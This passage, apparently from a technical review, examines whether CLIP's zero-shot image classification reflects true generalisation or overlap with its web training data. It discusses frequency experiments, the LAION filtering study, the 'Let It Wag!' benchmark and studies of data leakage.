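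A 2021 experiment by Radford and colleagues helps with this problem. They trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on two datasets of equal size, one from the photo collection YFCC100M and one from CLIP's web data, and tested both models on the same classes. They suspected that photographers' favourite subjects, such as birds and flowers, were more common in YFCC100M, and that cars were more common in the web data.

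| Test | Linear classifier, YFCC | Linear classifier, web data | Zero-shot, YFCC | Zero-shot, web data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | 47.4% | 35.3% | 19.9% | 4.5% |
| Flowers | 94.4% | 89.8% | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| Cars | 31.4% | 50.3% | 3.8% | 10.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.0% | 60.8% | 31.3% | 27.6% |
| Average of all tests | 65.5% | 66.6% | 29.6% | 30.0% |

The averages are nearly equal, but the results for birds, flowers and cars differ greatly. Both networks were tested on the same classes, so the difficulty of the classes cannot explain these differences. Radford and colleagues did not count the bird or car pictures in the two sets, but their explanation fits the later results on frequency.

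For flowers, the two sets of features differed by only 4.6 points when a linear classifier was trained on labelled images, but the gap was 26.9 points in the zero-shot test. The web-trained network had learned features that separated the flowers well, but it had not connected them to the right names. Pretraining on unseen classes can therefore give CLIP both better features and a learned link to the class name. DINO and an ImageNet network with its output layer removed supply only the features.

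To test the models on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built a dataset called "Let It Wag!", with 130,000 images of 290 of the least frequent concepts, such as eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on the new test, so the gap was smaller for models that did better on ImageNet. Some of the gap could be due to difficulty rather than rarity, since worm snakes may be hard to tell from other snakes however many pictures there are. Training a classifier on equal numbers of pictures of common and rare classes would show how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

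The new dataset doesn't test unseen classes either, because its concepts are rare in the pretraining data rather than absent from it. The frequency trend can't predict accuracy for an absent class, because it uses the logarithm of frequency, which is undefined at zero.

### Retraining CLIP without similar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP on altered data from LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images. They used tests that show ImageNet's classes in other styles, such as the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-trained networks do badly on drawings, whereas CLIP does fairly well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspected that this was simply because LAION contained similar drawings.

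Some evidence supported this suspicion. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches when LAION had nothing similar, and up to 69% when LAION had a copy.

For the main experiment, they first removed redundant images from LAION, which left about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training images with captions such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. For each test image t, they found the most similar ImageNet training image. They then deleted every LAION image x that was more similar to t than that one:

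delete x if s(t, x) > max s(t, x′), over all ImageNet training images x′

Here s is the cosine similarity between the features of two images, computed with a CLIP network. For example, if the ImageNet photograph closest to a drawing of a dog had a similarity of 0.6 to it, every LAION picture with a similarity to the drawing above 0.6 would be removed. The remaining training set was no closer to any test image than ImageNet was. The researchers trained a new CLIP model on the filtered data for each test, and another after filtering for all six tests at once.

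| Test | LAION images deleted for this test | Accuracy before | After filtering for this test | After filtering for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.7% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
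| ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected test set) | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and positions) | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% | 44.4% |

Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on the drawings and by 3.4 on the renditions, and hardly changed elsewhere. The filtered CLIP still classified 44.8% of the drawings correctly, while an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would be expected to classify only about 14% correctly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training images very similar to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and attributed the rest to the scale and diversity of its data.

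They do not claim to have removed all drawings from the training set, which could still include less similar drawings of dogs and drawings of other animals. They leave open whether CLIP could recognise a drawing of a dog after training only on photographs of dogs and drawings of other things.

The filtering left every class name in place, which matters more for zero-shot learning. Adding ImageNet's training images also ensured that the training set had hundreds of correctly captioned photographs of nearly every test class. The experiment tests whether CLIP can recognise familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, so its good result is not evidence about unseen classes.

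The two studies reach very different conclusions, but their results are compatible. For the test on drawings, Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted about 4% of the training images, and CLIP kept most of its accuracy. Udandarao and colleagues used a related method to delete 50 million images from a similar set of 200 million. Accuracy fell substantially, but the relation between frequency and accuracy remained. Having many pictures of a class seems to matter more for CLIP's accuracy than having pictures that closely resemble the test images.

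Neither study removed every picture of a class and retrained the network, which Wen and Brbić did with ImageNet. This would be difficult with captioned web data, because searching the captions for "horse" would miss pictures of horses whose captions don't mention them, and an image tagger also makes mistakes. Without such an experiment, it is unclear how well CLIP would recognise a class that was absent from its training data.

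### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Much attribute-based zero-shot work still uses the 2017 benchmarks and ImageNet-1K. *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* used both in December 2025, with a medium-sized vision transformer, ViT-Base, and Pu and colleagues used the same benchmarks in 2026. The main change since 2017 is that many papers now use a vision transformer instead of ResNet-101.

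The pretraining data is not always clear. *Attend and Enrich* (2024) uses the proposed splits and extracts its features with ViT-Base, but its implementation details don't name the pretraining set. ViT-Base weights exist for both versions of ImageNet, so a reader can't determine from the network's name alone whether the unseen classes were absent from pretraining.

Researchers usually keep systems based on CLIP separate from these. The results table in *Progressive Semantic-Guided Vision Transformer for Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) marks methods that use large image–text models with a symbol. *Image-free Classifier Injection for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023) described CLIP as a different line of work from its own, which extends specialised classifiers to new classes, but suggested the two could be combined. The separation is sensible because a system trained on captioned images of horses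 has an easier task than one given only a list of a horse's attributes.

Studies that still use the 2017 splits also rely on a single division of the classes, a problem that checking the pretraining classes does not solve. Rossi and colleagues tested recent methods on other divisions and found that accuracy changed widely and often fell.

For image–text models, the usual check is still a search for copied images. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, compared seven datasets using CLIP features. They counted two images as identical if their cosine similarity was at least 0.98, and nearly identical if between 0.95 and 0.98. By this measure, 4.64% of ImageNet's test images and 10.67% of those in OpenImages, another large photo collection, have a match in LAION.

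They then tested a public version of CLIP, trained on LAION, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. It classified 67.65% of the 2,281 matched images correctly, compared with 53.54% of the others and 54.84% of a random sample of the same size. Overall accuracy was 54.18%, so the matched images raised it by 0.64 points, about as much as the largest increase that Radford and colleagues had found. Some of the 14-point difference between matched and unmatched images may be because pictures with near-copies on the web are typical, easy examples of their class. The random sample doesn't control for this, but testing the same images on a model that wasn't trained on LAION would.

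The counts also depend heavily on the detection method. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for only 0.14% of ImageNet's validation images, about a thirtieth of the share that Ramos and colleagues found. Even Ramos and colleagues' looser threshold caught only 16% of copies that had been cropped, rotated or otherwise altered, so their figure is probably too low.

Ramos and colleagues recommend removing copies from the training set or, if that is impossible, from the test set. This would make scores on existing datasets more trustworthy, but it would leave other pictures of the same classes in the training data.

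As of December 2026, no widely used benchmark appears to have unseen classes that researchers have checked against web-scale training data. "Let It Wag!" comes closest, but it selects classes for being rare in such data rather than absent from it. Testing only on photographs taken after a model's training data was collected would rule out copies, but a new photograph of a horse would still show a familiar animal. A stricter test could use things that did not exist or had no name when the data was collected, such as a new product or a newly described species. These classes would need regular replacement because the next collection of web images would probably include them.
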